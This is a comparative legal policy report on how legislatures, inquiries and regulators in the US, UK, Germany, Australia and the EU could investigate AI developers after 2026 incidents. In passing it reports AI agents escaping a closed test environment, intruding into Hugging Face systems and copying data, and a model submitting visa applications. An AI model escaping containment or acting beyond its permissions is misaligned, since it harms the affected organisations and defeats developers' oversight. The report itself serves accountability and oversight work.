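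On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercises that power because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the dissenters objected that the Constitution contains nothing specific about removal and that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law.

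The majority did not say exactly where executive power ends. In a passage joined by five of its six justices, it noted that not every office Congress creates has such power, citing *Buckley*'s description of work "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress legislate. A board that only investigated accidents might seem to fit that description.

The first court to apply the ruling to an investigation board disagreed, holding that members of the NTSB exercise executive power and that Congress cannot protect them from removal. Dabney Friedrich, a federal district judge, made the decision on 31 October 2026 when she dismissed a case brought by Alvin Brown, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. President Trump had removed Brown from the board in May 2025 in a brief email that gave no reason. Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump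 amended complaint* (2025) argued that the board's members do not exercise substantial executive power. By the time the case was dismissed, the president had fired a second member, Todd Inman, a Republican who called his dismissal "a political hit job", Fortune (2026) reported.

Markey's proposed AI board would have the same difficulty, because the president would appoint its members and it could compel evidence from companies. Its supporters could argue that it differs from the NTSB, which also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, and that deciding such appeals looks more like executive power than writing a report does. Opponents could cite the statement in *Slaughter* that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, which might well cover a subpoena to OpenAI. A higher court may eventually decide the question,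 but Congress would be unwise to design a board that depends on a favourable ruling.

If a court struck down the members' job protection, the board would probably survive, because in earlier cases the Supreme Court removed only the invalid protection and left the agency in place. Congress should decide in advance whether it would want an investigative board with subpoena power whose members the president could fire at will.

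| Body | Who would choose its leaders | Could it make rules or penalise companies? | Could the president fire its leaders at will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission appointed by Congress | Congressional leaders | No | Probably not, if it only investigates and reports |
| Markey's investigation board | President, with the Senate's consent | No, under the bill | Probably, if other courts follow the NTSB ruling |
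| Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Yes | Unsettled, but the president can fire the Commerce Secretary |

Congress could also protect a board by requiring a minimum number of members (a quorum) or more than a simple majority before it can act, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. Either rule could stop a president's allies from controlling the board's decisions, but could also prevent the board from acting at all. The NTSB has five seats and a quorum of three, so a president could paralyse it by firing three members and nominating no replacements. For an investigation board, it would make more sense to let any two members open a case and require four votes to close one early.

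A safer option might be a permanent congressional commission. Congressional leaders choose the twelve members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which has advised Congress since the early 2000s. An AI version could investigate incidents and send its findings to lawmakers, leaving enforcement to the Commerce Department. The president could not easily stop an investigation by dismissing the commission's members. But the more the commission acted like an inspector, for example by entering offices on its own authority, the stronger the argument that it was exercising executive power.

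### State laws and the executive order against them

States can regulate AI developers unless a valid federal law prevents it. Congress can override state law, which is called preemption, but the president cannot do so by executive order alone. President Trump's December 2025 executive order instead created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected.

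The threat to funding is legally doubtful. The Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal grants must be clear when a state accepts the money, and Congress created the broadband programme in 2021 without mentioning AI laws. The administration could reply that the statute gives the Commerce Department discretion over how to distribute the money.

The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado on 24 April 2026. This was apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer Rose's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because the law required companies to prevent unintended discrimination but allowed some discrimination meant to increase diversity. In its complaint, quoted in Prentzel's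 *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI in effort to block Colorado AI* (2026), the department also called the law's assessment and disclosure requirements onerous.

The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not deal with race or sex. No constitutional challenge to either law appears to have reached a court. A challenger could make the same claim xAI made against Colorado, that the state was regulating conduct in other states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, which implies some limits on what states may do even when Congress has not acted.

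That claim became harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' challenge and refused to adopt a general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere. SB 53 treats developers from every state alike, and the largest are mostly Californian. A challenger could still argue that dozens of different reporting systems would burden national commerce more than they helped any one state. New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline add little burden, since a company that meets the first also meets the second. Conflicting definitions or fifty different forms would strengthen the argument.

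### How the FRONTIER Act treats the states

Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Later proposals are narrower.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | Laws on deployment and use; laws not specific to AI |
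| FRONTIER Act, July text | Rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and verification, and incident reporting | Laws not specific to AI; rules on use; protections for children; rules for the state's own purchases |
| FRONTIER Act, revision as reported by Politico | Only laws less stringent than the federal one | Stricter laws |

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. It would also let officials compare incidents across companies. But if Congress preempted SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the federal definition of an incident would be the only one in the country, and no state could correct it if the next failure showed it was too weak.

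The July text targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law, according to the summary from Trahan's office. The summary says that states could not impose "new" substantive obligations, and a court might read "new" as sparing laws already in force. It is also unclear whether SB 53's whistleblower protections would survive. If they counted as part of the state's reporting system, employees would lose them without gaining federal ones.

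California's lawsuit against OpenAI would have a good chance of surviving because it relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. State attorneys general could also sue under the FRONTIER Act, but the July text limits state suits over violations of the verification rules. If the US attorney general sued a company first, no state could sue it over the same violation while the federal case was pending. If a state had sued first, a later federal suit would put the state's case on hold.

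The Constitution also limits how Congress may displace state law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that told states not to authorise sports betting. Congress may regulate companies directly and override conflicting state rules, but it may not order state legislatures not to act. Opponents could use this argument against a bare moratorium on state AI laws. Defenders would answer that a moratorium gives companies a federal right to be free of certain state rules, which the Court has allowed for airlines. The FRONTIER Act is safer because it imposes federal duties on developers. It also lets state attorneys general decide whether to receive incident reports, which matters because Congress cannot force state officials to administer a federal programme.

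The revised version would preserve more state authority, but courts would then have to decide how to compare a federal and a state law when each is stricter in some respects. The July text, for example, sets a shorter deadline for incident reports than SB 53 but lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections. A court that compared the laws as a whole might find all of SB 53 preempted or none of it, while under a provision-by-provision comparison, developers would follow the federal deadline and the state's whistleblower rules. Congress could resolve this by specifying which comparison it intends.

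## Commissions and compelled disclosure in parliamentary systems and the European Union

American voters elect Congress and the president separately, so a party that controls Congress can investigate a president from the other party. In a parliamentary system, the government stays in office only while most members of the elected chamber support it. A vote to investigate the government's mistakes therefore usually needs support from the government's allies.

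A governing party can question OpenAI without harming itself if a private company is the only suspect. It has more to lose if a government institute tested the model, government departments bought it, or ministers courted the developer's investment. Some countries address this conflict of interest by letting a minority of legislators start an inquiry. Others give the work to an outsider whom ministers appoint but do not direct. Without either arrangement, the inquiry may have to wait for the next government.

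### British select committees

The House of Commons has a select committee for every government department. Sustainable Governance Indicators, a comparison of how countries are governed, reports that Members of Parliament (MPs) elect the chairs, some of whom must come from opposition parties, and that chairs can choose what to investigate. Committees may also call private companies to account, according to a UK Parliament transcript of a senior Commons official speaking to MPs.

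In September 2026 the business committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on AI security. Its notice, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), listed possible questions, including whether the companies accepted mandatory reporting of serious incidents. All four sent representatives on 13 October. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic testified first about the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and MPs immediately put their evidence to the companies.

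OpenAI's and Anthropic's heads of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa represented the companies. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company had scrapped the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. A regional policy chief can explain a company's position but is unlikely to know which engineers saw the agents' message board in May.

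Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to Labour, the governing party. Even so, the committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a duty to report incidents. It also notes that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, depends on voluntary cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also notes that the institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model. The committee wants a separate regulator that could pause risky training and block releases, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

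Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister in September what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also raised a possible conflict of interest, because the chair of a public research agency, who had previously advised the prime minister on AI, was taking a senior role at Anthropic while keeping his public post. Ties like these are a reason not to give ministers sole power to decide whether to investigate a developer.

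A committee can summon a witness who is in Britain, but it can do little if the witness refuses. The Commons can declare the person in contempt, but it has not fined anyone since 1666. When Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, ignored a summons from a committee investigating fake news, the Commons only admonished him, in 2019. Witnesses who lie have risked little more. According to the Hansard Society, a committee concluded in 2012 that witnesses from the newspaper publisher News International had lied to it about phone hacking. The Commons admonished two of them in 2016.

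The Commons Privileges Committee proposed making it a crime to ignore a summons, punishable by a fine or imprisonment, according to Equally Ours' *Committee of Privileges report*. The proposal was deliberately modest and would not have required witnesses to answer questions once they appeared, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The committee left the decision to the Commons, and refusal still carries no legal or financial penalty, according to the Institute for Government's explainer *European Parliamentary Committees of Inquiry*.

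### Inquiries under the 2005 Act

British law gives public inquiries much stronger powers. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, a minister may set one up when events have caused, or could cause, public concern, so a failure at a private company can qualify. The minister appoints the chair. The minister also writes the terms of reference and may later change them. The minister may suspend the inquiry or end it early, but must give Parliament the reasons.

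The opposition has no right to demand such an inquiry, although a court can sometimes put pressure on the government to hold one. After the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko died of radioactive poisoning in London, the home secretary declined to order an inquiry. Litvinenko's widow challenged that decision, and in February 2014 the High Court told the home secretary to reconsider. The government announced an inquiry that July. European human rights law helps families in such cases because it requires an effective investigation of some deaths, but it would give little help to a company whose data an AI agent had copied.

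Once an inquiry begins, its chair can order people to testify and hand over documents. The chair can also demand "any other thing" for inspection or testing, which could arguably include a developer's model. Most people comply with an informal request, so a formal order is usually unnecessary, according to notes published with the *Inquiries Act 2005*. An order can still help a willing employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

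Under the Act as passed, anyone in England and Wales who ignores an order without a reasonable excuse can face up to 51 weeks in prison and a fine of up to £1,000. A company cannot be imprisoned, and a fine that small would do little to deter a frontier developer. The chair would do better to ask the High Court to enforce the order, because the court can punish continued refusal as contempt with an unlimited fine. The Act also makes it a crime to destroy relevant documents, but only during an inquiry. A developer that deleted its logs a week before a minister set up the inquiry would not break that rule, though it might break another law.

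Inquiries can use these powers against the government that created them. In July 2023 the High Court ruled that the Cabinet Office had to give the Covid-19 inquiry the unredacted messages of former prime minister Boris Johnson. No minister has ever ended an inquiry or removed its chair, according to the Institute for Government's *Public inquiries*. Ministers have more influence at the start, when they can refuse an inquiry or give it a narrow mandate.

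The closest British precedent for an AI inquiry is the inquiry into Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Errors in the software made it look as if people running local branches had stolen money, and courts convicted more than 900 of them. The inquiry began in 2020 without legal powers, and the government gave it those powers the next year by making it statutory. It needed them in 2023, when the Post Office had repeatedly disclosed documents late and the chair, Wyn Williams, said he would issue orders backed by criminal penalties.

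The Institute for Government found that completed British inquiries launched since 1990 took just over three years on average. Those with statutory powers took about twice as long as those without. At the overall average, an inquiry announced now into the incidents of 2026 would report around the beginning of 2030.

The government also has no general legal duty to act on an inquiry's report or even respond to it. In 2014, a House of Lords committee proposed giving bodies that receive recommendations three months to accept or reject them, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ministers attacked for setting up public inquiries with inadequate powers*. Japan goes further by requiring its government to report every year on its response to the Fukushima commission.

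A bill now before Parliament is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 people died and which the police tried to blame on supporters. It would require public officials to tell an inquiry that they have relevant information, point out the most important parts and correct their own errors. Someone who deliberately obstructed an inquiry by failing to do this could face two years in prison, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026).

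The duty would also cover some private companies, including those directly contracted to provide a public service that significantly affected the public in the incident under investigation. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* suggests that this may be among the bill's most important features for business. A developer whose model wrongly stopped people's benefits under a government contract could have to volunteer what it knew. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably fall outside the duty because OpenAI was testing its own models, not providing a public service.

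### Germany's right for a quarter of the Bundestag

Germany's constitution requires the Bundestag, the elected chamber, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. The parties share the committee's seats in proportion to their strength in the Bundestag, so the government's supporters usually hold a majority. So that this majority can't block the work, a quarter of the committee's members can require it to hear a witness or obtain a document, as long as the request is lawful and the evidence is obtainable.

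Opposition parties used this right after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, when €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold could not be found. The committee questioned the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, and Chancellor Angela Merkel about why regulators had missed the fraud. It could not question Jan Marsalek, the executive at the centre of the scandal, because he had fled the country.

A quarter of the Bundestag's members can be hard to assemble. After the February 2025 election, the threshold was 158 of 630 members. The far-right AfD had 152 and the Greens and the Left together had 149, so neither group could force an inquiry without support from the other or from some members of the governing parties. In 2014, when the opposition was even smaller, the Bundestag temporarily changed its rules so that 120 members were enough.

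Refusing to cooperate is riskier in Germany than before a British select committee. A German committee can fine an absent witness up to €10,000 and have the person brought in. A judge can order up to six months' detention for a witness who refuses to testify without a legal excuse, and can authorise searches and the seizure of documents. The fine would be negligible for a large AI company, so detention and seizure are the main deterrents.

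A Bundestag committee investigated Neue Heimat, a housing company owned by trade unions. In October 1986 police arrested Alfons Lappas, the head of Neue Heimat's parent company, because he had refused to answer the committee's questions. The Federal Constitutional Court later confirmed that a committee could have a private company's internal records seized, provided that it protected legitimate secrets. But the court relied partly on the tax privileges Neue Heimat had received, so a foreign AI developer without German subsidies could argue that its internal affairs were outside the Bundestag's remit. The government's dealings with the developer would clearly be within it.

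### Australia's royal commissions and Robodebt

Australian governments investigate the most serious failures through royal commissions, which are temporary inquiries usually led by a current or former judge. The Governor-General formally appoints the commissioner but acts on ministers' advice. As in Britain, the opposition cannot start one.

Parliament can make it politically difficult for a government to refuse a commission. Australian Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull resisted a royal commission on banking for more than a year. He agreed to one in November 2017, after several members of his own coalition threatened to vote with the opposition for a parliamentary inquiry and the largest banks asked him to end the uncertainty. During the hearings, the financial company AMP admitted that it had repeatedly misled its regulator about charging customers for services they never received. Its chief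 executive and chair resigned within weeks. This is encouraging for AI oversight because the commission uncovered false statements that a private company had made to its regulator.

In 2022 and 2023, a royal commission examined Robodebt, a government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme relied on a simple calculation, not machine learning. It divided a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the average with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency for each fortnight.

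Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while receiving benefits. The system would average their earnings over the whole year and treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. It would then demand repayment unless they could prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips several years old. The method was accurate only if someone's income had been steady all year, which is rare among people who move in and out of work.

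A Senate committee had examined the scheme while it was running and afterwards, but ministers refused to release the legal advice behind it. By then the government had conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It had also agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts. Still, nobody outside government knew who had been warned. Labor promised a royal commission, won the May 2022 election and appointed Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, that August.

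Holmes could summon witnesses and documents, and anyone who refused without a reasonable excuse faced up to two years in prison. Under Australian law, witnesses must also generally answer questions even if the answers might incriminate them, unless they already face charges over the matter. Courts cannot use the answers against them, but prosecutors may use other evidence the answers lead to. This protection is weaker than American immunity. Such a rule would make it easier to question engineers about a failure at an AI company.

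In her July 2023 report, Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the law. Officials later misled the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, whose published findings then helped the government defend the scheme. Holmes also questioned the consulting firm PwC, which had received nearly A$1 million for a review but never delivered a final report.

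The government accepted nearly all of the report's 57 recommendations, at least in principle. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, after their lawyers used evidence from the commission to challenge the earlier settlement. The national anti-corruption agency declined in 2024 to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025 after an official inspector criticised how the agency had made it.

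Robodebt shows that a royal commission can discover a great deal in under a year, but also that its appointment can depend on an election, since the government that had run the scheme did not appoint one. Australia's Senate offers an alternative because governments seldom control it. Most Australian parliaments give their committees power to summon witnesses and order documents (O'Loan 2023). The federal Senate can punish contempt by jailing a person for up to six months or fining a company up to A$25,000, though it hardly ever does.

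### The European Parliament's weak hand

A quarter of the European Parliament's 720 members can request a temporary committee of inquiry, but unlike in Germany, a majority must approve it. The committee may examine only alleged breaches of EU law or failures in carrying it out. It could investigate whether the European Commission, the EU's executive, had enforced the AI Act properly after the Hugging Face intrusion, but not OpenAI's conduct if no question of EU law arose.

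These European Parliament committees can invite a company to testify but cannot force it to, and a false answer carries no criminal penalty under EU law. The Parliament can at most embarrass a company or restrict its lobbyists. In 2024 it withdrew access passes from Amazon's lobbyists after the company declined several invitations to discuss conditions in its warehouses. According to the professional association IAPP, Anthropic declined in the spring of 2026 to meet members about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

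The European Parliament has tried for years to obtain stronger powers of inquiry. The treaties let it propose a regulation on how its inquiries work, but the regulation needs the consent of the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments. These two institutions, which are the ones Parliament's committees mainly investigate, have not agreed.

### What the Commission can demand

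The European Commission has the powers that the Parliament lacks. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through direct technical access and appoint outside experts to help. It can then require a developer to reduce a risk or, if necessary, withdraw a model from the European market. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) adds that officials may question company staff. Fortune reported in July that the office was hiring 38 more people and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

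A developer can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties, giving misleading answers, or refusing to provide documents or access. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million. California's SB 53, by comparison, allows $1 million per violation.

Before these powers took effect, the Commission's AI Office and outside evaluators struggled for months to gain access to some models, including Mythos, according to The Next Web. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency was testing Mythos 5 by September. Anthropic had announced Mythos five months earlier. It is unclear whether the new powers or continued negotiation led to this access.

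The Commission also received information before legislators did. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before going public. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the Parliament, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true, because the Commission was not required to tell legislators what it had heard.

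### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026, after meeting its panel of scientific experts, the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information about safety, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models' use. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described this as the start of an investigation, but the Commission has not opened formal proceedings and, as of 4 December, was still assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, it plans to open proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could be delayed until January.

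The companies' best defence may be the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for such work, and this exclusion would arguably cover the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market.

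That reply makes sense as policy but goes beyond the words of the Act, whose criterion is whether a developer has put a model on the market, not whether the model has escaped. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes agents breaking out of a closed test.

The Commission has a stronger case over models already on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, because a developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks of a model it sells. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then examine OpenAI's safety procedures without proving that the prototype itself was covered.

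Timing is also a problem, because the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August, after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI could argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission could focus instead on weaknesses that continued after that date, or on later incidents such as the visa applications Anthropic's model submitted in August. EU judges would probably have to settle both disputes.

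No group of legislators can make the European Commission pursue or drop a case. The Commission is formally independent of national governments, but it negotiates with the United States on trade, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. It might therefore drop a case more for diplomatic reasons than because of the evidence. The expert panel can formally alert the Commission to a systemic risk but cannot open an investigation itself.

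### Reaching evidence in the United States

Most of the important records about OpenAI and Anthropic are in the United States, where a foreign summons has no force of its own. A British inquiry can demand documents that someone in Britain possesses or has a right to possess. OpenAI's British subsidiary may have no right to its parent company's logs or staff messages. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so an inquiry could demand much more of its records.

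A parliament can sometimes obtain a foreign company's documents when someone who holds them visits the country. In 2018 a UK House of Commons committee wanted internal Facebook documents that Six4Three, an American software company, had obtained in a California lawsuit and that a judge there had ordered kept secret. When Six4Three's founder visited London on business, Parliament sent an official to his hotel and warned him that he could face a fine or imprisonment. He handed over the documents, and the committee published about 250 pages. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had refused repeated invitations to testify, and could do so without penalty while he stayed in California.

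A US federal law known as section 1782 lets a judge order a person or company in the court's district to provide evidence for use in a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that the European Commission could count as a tribunal when deciding a competition complaint. The Commission would probably qualify under the AI Act too, since it can impose fines that courts then review. British inquiries and Australian royal commissions are less likely to qualify because they do not decide anyone's legal liability. Even when the law applies, a judge may refuse to help. Existing agreements that let British and Australian authorities request data directly from American technology companies cover only serious crimes.

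The EU can pressure a company without going to an American court. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before selling a general-purpose model there, and the Commission can restrict sales if the developer does not cooperate. This works only while the developer wants European customers. If it keeps its strongest model for internal use in the United States, the Commission has no sales of that model to restrict.

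Foreign investigators can also start with evidence from the victims, since European and Australian organisations whose systems an agent entered have their own logs. The developer's former employees can testify wherever they live. A treaty could let investigators combine this evidence with the developer's. Under international aviation rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country where it was manufactured has a right to take part. An AI agreement could similarly let investigators from an affected country join an investigation in the developer's country. The British business committee is collecting evidence on a possible international AI convention, which could include such a right.

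### What other countries could copy

The British Parliament could adopt any of these features by ordinary law. Australia could adopt most of them the same way, but its constitution allows only courts to punish, so a royal commission could not imprison witnesses itself. Germany would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to weaken its minority right. The EU could strengthen the European Parliament's inquiries without changing its treaties, but only with the consent of the Commission and the Council.

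The U.S. House or Senate could change its rules to give a quarter of its members the right to start an investigation. A later majority could repeal that change, because the Constitution lets each chamber write its own rules. The last column of the table shows what the United States would need in order to copy the strongest version of each feature.

| Feature | United Kingdom | Germany | Australia | European Union | United States | What copying it would take |
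|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority right to investigate | None; some select committees have opposition chairs | A quarter of the Bundestag can force an inquiry | None; the opposition can often win a Senate vote | A quarter of the Parliament can request an inquiry, but a majority decides | None against companies | Ordinary statute or chamber rules; constitutional change to protect the right from a later majority |
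| Compulsion | Strong for statutory inquiries, weak for select committees | Fines, detention and court-ordered seizure | Prison for defying a royal commission | Large fines by the Commission; none by the Parliament | Subpoenas, often slow to enforce | Ordinary statute |
| Independence from ministers | Ministers start inquiries and can end them, but do not run them | High, because the opposition can start an inquiry and demand evidence | Ministers appoint royal commissions but do not run them | Commission independent of national governments, but open to political pressure | High for commissions chosen by Congress; low for boards whose members the president can fire | Ordinary statute for a congressional commission; probably constitutional change to protect members of an executive board |
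| Follow-up duty | None in law for inquiries | None | None in law for royal commissions | None after a Parliament inquiry; the Commission can order a developer to act | None in general; the transportation secretary must answer the NTSB within 90 days | Ordinary statute |
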